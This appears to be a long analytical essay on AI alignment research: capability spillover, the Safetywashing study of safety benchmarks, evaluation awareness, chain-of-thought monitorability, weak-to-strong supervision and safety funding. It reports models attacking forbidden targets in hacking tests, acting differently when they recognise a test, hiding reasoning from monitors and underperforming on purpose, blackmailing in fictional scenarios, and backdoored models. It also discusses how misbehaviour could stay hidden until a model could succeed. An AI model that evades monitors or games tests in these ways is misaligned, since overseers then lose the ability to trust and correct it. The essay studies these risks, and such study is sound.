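Agents built on language models broke into a company in 2026 without a cat's understanding of the physical world, which makes it hard to argue that control research can wait, even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence. If human-level AI does need a different design, as he argues, some alignment research on language models may not carry over to it, although there would probably be more time to redo that work. His own proposed design would still have an alignment problem, because somebody would have to specify the permanent part of its cost function, and a mistake there would give the system a wrong goal that it could never unlearn.

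### How safety work can add to capability

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety work also makes AI systems more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues developed an early version in 2017 to teach systems goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip.

To apply it to a language model, developers usually begin by having people write good answers for the model to imitate. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

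P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Before RLHF, a model given a question might respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Afterwards it usually tries to answer. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. RLHF may have taught models few new skills, but it made their existing skills much easier to sell. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the industry.

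*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a more general way that alignment research could speed AI up. Companies can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems, either as products or to automate research, so unsolved alignment problems may be slowing capability progress, and solving them would remove that obstacle. Even research that only measures AI may speed it up. A respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that work on predicting new capabilities would also advance AI that people could misuse, and so offset the gain in safety.

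In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that other researchers would soon have found ways to make language models useful, and that holding the method back would have slowed progress only temporarily and led to a more abrupt jump later. These claims can't be tested, and he is not a neutral judge of his own method. Still, his first point affects how to count spillover. If capability researchers would have found the same technique two months later, the safety researchers who published it brought it forward by two months at most.

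### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They collected the scores of a set of language models, including 26 chat models, on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum served as each model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

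Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. A rank correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They called any correlation below 40% low.

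| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for scalable oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37.3% |
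| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not giving in to the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A company could train a larger model, report its better TruthfulQA score and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The correlation can depend heavily on which measure is used. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation.

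Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a shorter account of the study, adds that computing power for safety may be scarce once AI starts to automate research, and that nobody should waste it on goals roughly equivalent to making models smarter.

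The advice is sensible, but the correlations show only that more capable models do better on certain safety tests. They don't show whether a method that improves a safety score also makes a model more capable. To find that out, researchers would have to apply the method to a model and test its capability before and after. Even that test would miss the money that a better product attracts, which was the effect that mattered most with RLHF.

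A high correlation with capability may also mean that a test is poor, not that larger models will solve the problem. A model can learn the right answers about ethics without acting on them. MACHIAVELLI places models in text adventure games and records their harmful and power-seeking choices, and more capable models tended to do worse on it. The correlations can also change over time. TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability when models were weaker, and the authors thought the same might happen with sycophancy.

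### Measurements since 2024

Later studies confirm part of this picture but also complicate it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models tend to do with dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability (10% on Ren and colleagues' scale). This fits the contrast between knowing ethics and acting on it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Test format also mattered, as benchmarks that used another AI model as the judge tended to give similar results even when they were supposed to measure different things.

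One of their examples is BBQ, the bias test in the table above. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Yet this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models. AlgorithmWatch could fairly object that a company might pass off better reasoning as progress against discrimination.

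Agents are harder still to score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to judge whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. In the first seven models, good results on R-Judge seemed to go with bad results on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 with those seven models to +0.02 with 18.

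Wang and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models but −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40, and the difference could be due to chance. This instability is a reason to be cautious about individual figures in *Safetywashing*, which relied on a similar number of chat models. Wang and colleagues used GPQA only as a measure of knowledge, although its makers had hoped it would support research on oversight.

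### One month against three

Suppose AGI is 24 months away and adequate alignment is 30 months away, and a research project would bring AGI forward by one month and alignment by three. AGI would then arrive after 23 months and alignment after 27, so the period with AGI but without adequate alignment would shrink from six months to four. In general, a project that brings AGI forward by *a* months and alignment by *b* months shortens that period by *b* − *a* months.

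*Against racing to AGI* (2025) states the same condition in terms of capability instead of dates. A developer is safe only while its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, is above its "capability frontier", the level it has already reached. A project with spillover raises both, and helps if it raises the safety range faster.

The benefit of having two fewer unprotected months depends on how dangerous those months are. If each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk falls from about 5.9% to 3.9%. If the first AGI without adequate alignment is certain to escape control, four unprotected months are as bad as six, and the project only makes the loss of control happen a month sooner. Three such projects would close the gap, because AGI and alignment would then both arrive after 21 months.

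The trade is bad if alignment was going to be ready in time anyway, since the project then only leaves a month less for other preparations, such as new laws. It can also be bad if alignment needs two pieces of research and the project speeds up only one. If the other piece also takes 30 months, alignment still arrives after 30 months but AGI now arrives after 23, so the gap grows from six months to seven. If the spillover is certain but the safety result has only a probability *p* of working, the gap shrinks on average only if 3*p* is greater than 1, so the project needs a better than one-in-three chance of success.

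A competitor that copies only the useful part of a published method gets the extra month of speed without the three months of safety. It is more likely to adopt the whole method if safety and usefulness come together, as they largely did with RLHF, so some gain in usefulness may help a safety method spread. An enforced limit on capability would remove much of the problem, because a method that made models easier to improve could not then hasten the next dangerous model.

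## Whether methods developed on today's systems carry over to stronger ones

A project that brings alignment three months closer is worth having only if its results still work on the systems that need aligning. Early research accumulates if methods carry over from one generation of models to the next, but if they stop working at some level of capability, that research is much less useful, and delay or a more theoretical approach looks better.

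People disagree about priorities largely because they disagree about whether methods developed on today's systems will work on stronger ones. Amodei's case for pacing and Carlsmith's case for automation both depend on methods carrying over, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any method would still work on the first model able to overpower its developers.

If a method has even a small chance of failing with each new generation of AI systems, the risk builds up over time. Researchers can reduce this cumulative risk by repairing the method between generations, but only if they notice that it has failed.

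### Training that has carried over

Training on human feedback has carried over furthest, from simulated robots to assistants such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's Constitutional AI still relies on people in its first phase, then replaces some of the human judgements with an AI model's.

That record covers systems whose work people can judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warn in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that it is unclear how a model trained this way would behave on work people cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code.

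OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more recent evidence, comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, which OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, agents work on extremely hard hacking tasks while an easier but forbidden target is within reach. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it built no training tasks to match this test, although its training penalises cheating in other settings. The effect of that training seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar situation in a more capable model.

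It did not carry over everywhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking tests in which the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the setting was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

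### Reading the inside of larger models

Interpretability research began with networks too small to be useful. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers found readable features inside a single-layer language model, and a year later they did the same in a model that customers were using. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applied a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

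A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, *h*, which the next layer changes. A fixed matrix, *W*, turns the final list into a score for each possible next token. An older technique applied *W* directly to the earlier lists, but the results were often unreadable because early layers encode information differently. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how a small change to *h* in a given layer affects the final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the readout is

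softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, even if it never does.

These words often described something the model had registered but not written, such as a bug in a program or a suspicious search result. In safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these signals, the model could behave harmfully in ways it otherwise had not. They also examined two models that had learned to misbehave through special training. In one that wrote malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

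Anthropic reports that when its researchers stopped Claude from using these representations, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. This is good evidence that the words are part of the computation rather than a by-product of it. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its developers call it approximate and incomplete. The researchers also knew there was something to find in the two specially trained models.

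### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It could stop methods from carrying over to stronger systems, because developers choose methods by how well models behave in tests. In a simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

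Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested when they are not. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models from November. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions.

A simple calculation shows when this becomes serious. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, recognises a share *a* of tests, and misbehaves in a share *m* of all test runs. Its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing is then

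*m*/(1 − *a*)

With *a* at Apollo's 41.1%, this is 1.7 times the measured rate, which a developer could allow for. With *a* at 95%, it is twenty times the measured rate, and very few runs remain for estimating it. OpenAI tried a similar correction by leaving out every task in which either Astra's or Sol's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But this correction catches only the suspicion that models write down, and the Jacobian lens has revealed some that they leave unwritten.

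Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and argued that it follows a power law, a smooth curve that researchers could extend to larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each model family and found no such curve. It measured how well a simple probe of a model's internal numbers could separate test prompts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 for one six times as large, then fell to 0.69 before partly recovering. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size.

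The probe's best layer also changed with model size. It was near the last layer in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but near the first in those with 14 and 32 billion. A monitor designed to read the late layers because they were informative in the small models would therefore read the wrong layers in the large ones. Manek worked alone on models far smaller than frontier models, so the result is weak evidence about Astra, but it is still a reason to distrust any forecast that fits a single trend to models from different families.

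### Reasoning that is harder to read

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues) recommended monitoring what models write while they reason, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over this text, and called the limitation reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had much more control over it.

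OpenAI's test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark question with an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A model that cannot follow such an instruction probably cannot disguise its reasoning. In another test, OpenAI told models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, then measured how many of the deliberate errors a monitor could identify from the models' reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written reasoning, based on how long the problem would take a person.

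| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Followed instructions about the form of its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate errors that a monitor of its reasoning caught | nearly 100% | under 11% |
| Mathematics problems it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

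By these measures, Astra behaves better than Sol but gives monitors less evidence. When nobody told the models to hide anything, another model answered questions about what each had done. Astra was again generally harder to monitor from its reasoning, mostly because it wrote less, but it was easier to monitor from its actions alone.

These results don't show that Astra conceals anything in ordinary use, since the largest declines came when OpenAI told it to conceal things. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When a secret task required long reasoning, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions always caught it. The risk therefore seems largely confined to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. AISI's result suggests the number of such tasks is growing quickly, although its figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems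 in training.

Giving a monitor more text does not always help it catch violations. Exame reports that in a British simulation, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only a record of actions, but 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes made models better at reasoning without writing out their steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow. If so, the perplexity limit that Pachocki proposed would also slow the decline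 in monitorability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

Competition could speed up the decline. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers more than once, so more of the computation happens before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, to the point where nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

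The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models they tried it on, but researchers had deliberately made those models' reasoning less monitorable. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a decline that arose by itself in a frontier model.

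### A weaker model supervising a stronger one

The most direct attempt to study carry-over is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model stands in for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those labels. They then trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. The result is the share of the gap that the larger model recovers:

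recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. On chess puzzles, the best method passed the supervision through a series of intermediate models, much like the chain of handovers in the automation plan. Results were poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is discouraging because that task is the closest to how companies align their models.

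Burns and colleagues give two reasons the experiment may be too easy. A superhuman model will have learned much about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included many examples of people doing the tasks well, but there are no such examples of superhuman performance.

Later theory makes the second concern more pressing. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a strong model cannot learn from a weak supervisor without pretraining, because noise overwhelms the signal. Weak supervision seems to draw out what a model already knows, so it may fail where the relevant knowledge is hard to reach. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes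 the strong model copy the supervisor's errors.

Anthropic's automated researchers probably achieved the best later result on this problem, far outdoing two human researchers. Measuring such a result requires correct answers, which nobody will have for work that humans can't judge. The experiments also test only what happens when a supervisor makes honest mistakes. None of the students had anything to gain from misleading its supervisor.

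### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Some of these declines are gradual enough to measure and perhaps to forecast. On OpenAI's test of control over reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, followed by Sol at 16.1% and Astra at 60.9%. The odds of success rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. Another eightfold rise would take the next comparable model to about 93%. Three models are too few to trust this forecast, but anyone with access can check it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, would be a good model to test first.

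A failure that appears only once a system is capable enough to succeed at it leaves no such trend. Suppose a model has a goal nobody intended and behaves well whenever misbehaviour would fail. Every generation too weak to succeed would then have a perfect record, which would give no warning before the method stopped working. More tests of the same kind don't help. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm this would do. By a common statistical rule, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 3/20,000, or 0.015%, but that bound doesn't apply to a model with opportunities the test did not offer.

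To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers would have to vary opportunity as well as capability:

1. Developers choose a safety method and settle its details using only older models.
2. Before they test the next model, they publish a forecast of how often the method will fail on it.
3. They run the new model in isolated simulations that differ only in how likely a forbidden action seems to succeed, from impossible to almost certain.
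4. They repeat the runs while suppressing internal signs that the model has recognised a test, as Gurnee and colleagues did.
5. They include models with a deliberately planted goal of this kind, to check that the experiment would detect one.

If failures increase at much the same rate with each generation, regardless of how much opportunity models have to misbehave, the decline is gradual and forecasts should improve. But if a model misbehaves only when it seems likely to succeed, we can't use its good record elsewhere to predict how a stronger model with real opportunities would behave.

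*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) covers part of this design, but for a different failure, in which training on narrow, harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. A forecasting system learns from 12 weaker models, then predicts how five stronger ones will behave after training on data the system was not given. It is compared with several other forecasts, one of which assumes that a stronger model will do what most of the weaker ones did. Any method claimed to predict what carries over should at least outperform that assumption. However, the strongest models tested include GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the frontier, and the experiment does not vary what a model could gain by misbehaving.

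Even the full experiment's result would depend on the model mistaking a simulation for reality, because no responsible developer will give a model a real chance to escape control. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests might bring this about, provided that the suppression method also works on stronger models.

### The case for theory

Theoretical researchers claim an advantage here because a proof does not require observing the dangerous system first. Christiano and colleagues, for example, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even under worst-case assumptions. A solution would have to cover a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave. The solution would work at every level of capability if its assumptions held at every level.

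Such a proof applies to a model only if the model satisfies its assumptions, and nobody can currently check whether a frontier model does. Burns and colleagues note that most work on the central problem has stayed within theoretical frameworks and toy examples. MIRI worked on alignment theory for years before concluding that the research would not succeed in time. The Alignment Project funds both theoretical and empirical work, and lists its research areas roughly in that order.

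Theory and experiment can also support each other. A proof could establish which properties a model must have, and researchers could then use interpretability tools to test whether a real model has them. That would take many steps, each depending on earlier ones, so this kind of research needs time more than money.

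## How much is spent, how much would be justified, and what limits its use

Theoretical work may need time more than money, but most alignment and control research also needs money for salaries and chips. Nobody keeps a full account of the field's spending. The available estimates come from volunteers, grant databases and counts of papers, and are based on different definitions of the field.

### Money

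People who argue that the field is neglected often put worldwide spending at $100 million to $200 million a year. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* cites this range in asking policymakers for more money. Its footnote leads to a discussion below McAleese (2023), *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025. A reader there added up the main sources of funding, and the corrected total was $189 million. The figure therefore describes the field around 2023 and 2024.

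McAleese counted only research meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. The amounts for the large funds come from their grant databases, and the others are rough estimates.

| Source of funding in 2023 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million |
| AI companies' own safety staff | $32 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |
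| Universities, including a US government programme | $11 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million |
| Other individual donors | about $2 million |

These come to about $125 million, with a little double counting because Open Philanthropy also gave money to two of the other sources. OpenAI and an industry body each announced a further $10 million in grants that year. Spending had grown quickly from about $9 million in 2017, according to an earlier estimate that McAleese cites.

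The figure for companies is the weakest. McAleese guessed how many people worked on safety at Anthropic (10 to 40), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, and multiplied by a typical salary. He then doubled the result to cover overheads, based on the accounts of two non-profits. He thought the total was probably too low, because companies spend much more on computing power than non-profits do.

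Campaigners like to set the total against what technology companies spend on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Dividing by the two ends of the range gives

725 / 0.2 ≈ 3,600 and 725 / 0.1 = 7,250

so the four companies would spend $3,600 to $7,250 for every dollar that goes to safety research. The sum is correct, but it compares two things that have little to do with each other.

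The safety figure is two or three years older than the spending plans, and it leaves out most safety spending inside companies. If a frontier company spends $10 billion a year on computing power and uses 5% of it for safety, that one company spends $500 million on safety, more than twice the top of the range. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes the 5% share for a typical company, but the real share could be much lower. The paper cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, including capability research as well as safety.

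The $725 billion pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will last for years, and much of the capacity will run search engines, office software and other companies' websites, so it is not a research budget. The four firms also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be fairer to compare safety research with capability research in the same companies. In Gan's scenario, capability research gets half the computing power, so the ratio is ten to one rather than several thousand to one.

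Even an accurate ratio would not show how much spending on alignment is enough. Lee points out that the United States spends about 8,000 times as much on its military as the world spends on alignment, and concludes that anyone who accepts this must think AI is 8,000 times less dangerous. That conclusion holds only if an extra dollar does about as much good in either field. Lee argues that the benefits are unlikely to differ by a factor of thousands, but several readers replied that nobody knows what an extra dollar for alignment would do.

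### People and papers

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. The largest technical teams on his list were at the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30), while OpenAI had 15.

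Readers thought the technical count was too low. One put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were well above his old ones, and inferred that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, and that his new method also inflates the early years because it assumes each organisation always had as many staff as it has now. The non-technical count may be too high. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, one of whom commented on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to risks from transformative AI.

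The 600 technical researchers cost roughly $180 million a year if each costs $300,000, the lowest cost per employee in McAleese's earlier estimate. Twice as many would cost $360 million. Neither figure includes policy staff or large purchases of computing power, so total spending is now probably well above the range that campaigners quote.

Counts of publications vary even more with the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, trained a model to find articles on any topic commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Their number rose by 312% over the period, but their share stayed small because the rest of the field grew too. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and it includes some that have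 nothing to do with safety.

The share is larger at the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes a project that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The proportion classed as safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference that had not yet taken place. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training.

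Only nine papers were about control. That number overstates how neglected control is, because the project counted monitoring (53 papers) and safeguards (199) separately, and a good deal of control research appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts, not at conferences. Even if all 261 papers in the three categories count as control, they are about a ninth of the total.

Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. The project's team found such a connection for five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026, though it may have missed about a tenth of these connections. Even so, universities and ordinary research grants now seem to pay for much of the published work, and a total based on a few specialist funds leaves out that spending.

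### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest funder of this work outside the companies. It distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Of the conference papers, 120 acknowledge its support, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

When a field depends on one foundation for money, that foundation's preferences affect which organisations get funded. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists organisations that could use more money, including METR and the Center for AI Safety. Neither was receiving grants from the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy. Another donor might have judged them differently, but there were few others of that size.

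LawZero is a newer organisation with a broader group of backers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, founded it in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system that makes predictions about the world but has no goals and takes no actions of its own. It started with about $30 million from Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and others, which Bengio expected to cover about 18 months of basic research. By February 2026 it employed about 30 people and planned to grow to more than 100. It expected to spend most of its money on computing power.

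In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a much larger commitment, of up to $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation previously called Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to help with alignment theory, alongside experiments that don't involve large training runs. Part of the money will go to researchers elsewhere. The announcement does not give the number of years the grant covers, but the total is close to what the whole field was spending annually a few years earlier.

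The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, which is fast enough to be useful even in a short period of weak superintelligence. Coefficient Giving has also given far more to other causes. In the same month, it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which directs donations to health and poverty programmes, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*.

Resolution hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and people who grew rich from Anthropic will soon give even more. The field has reason to expect money from November's flotation but doesn't have it yet, because staff usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares. If large gifts follow, most will probably reach researchers in 2027 or later.

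Wealth of this kind would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on the companies it studies. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares loses money if research persuades governments to halt development. OpenAI already supports outside work directly, with $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Such money can still pay for good research, especially if the donor sells the shares first and lets somebody else choose the projects.

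### What the risk might justify

Whether a few hundred million dollars a year is too little depends on how large the risk is and how far spending can lower it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, approaches this much as a transport department decides whether to pay for a safer road. US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, removing a 1% chance of death is worth

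0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head, about $85,000. If the danger lies ten to twenty years away, people could spread the payment over the period and pay $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or roughly 6% to 12% of GDP.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this magnitude, not that the response was the right size.

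Jones's main calculation gives no weight to future generations, which answers part of AlgorithmWatch's objection that the case for spending rests on trillions of people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. But Jones's probability still comes from opinion. He takes 1% as a cautious figure because surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% or 10%.

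The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and no programme can promise that. Jones therefore needs an assumption about what spending achieves. Let *δ* be the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* the part of it that unlimited spending could remove, and *s* the share of GDP that goes to reducing it each year. The remaining risk is

(1 − *φ*)*δ* + *φδ*·e^(−*ks*)

where *k* measures how effective the spending is. To choose *k*, Jones asks what fraction *ξ* of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. If the danger arrives after *T* years, then *k* = −*T*·ln(1 − *ξ*).

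In his baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP would remove half of that half, and the danger arrives in ten years. This makes *k* about 6.9. The best policy in his model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which leaves a risk of

0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.67%

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
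|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model with ten million random combinations of assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of cases it was best to spend at least 1%. In a third of cases it was best to spend nothing. Those were mostly cases in which the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. His approximate rule is that spending is worthwhile only if

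*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

where *W* is what removing all the removable risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline *W* is about 0.6, so the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and the best amount would be zero.

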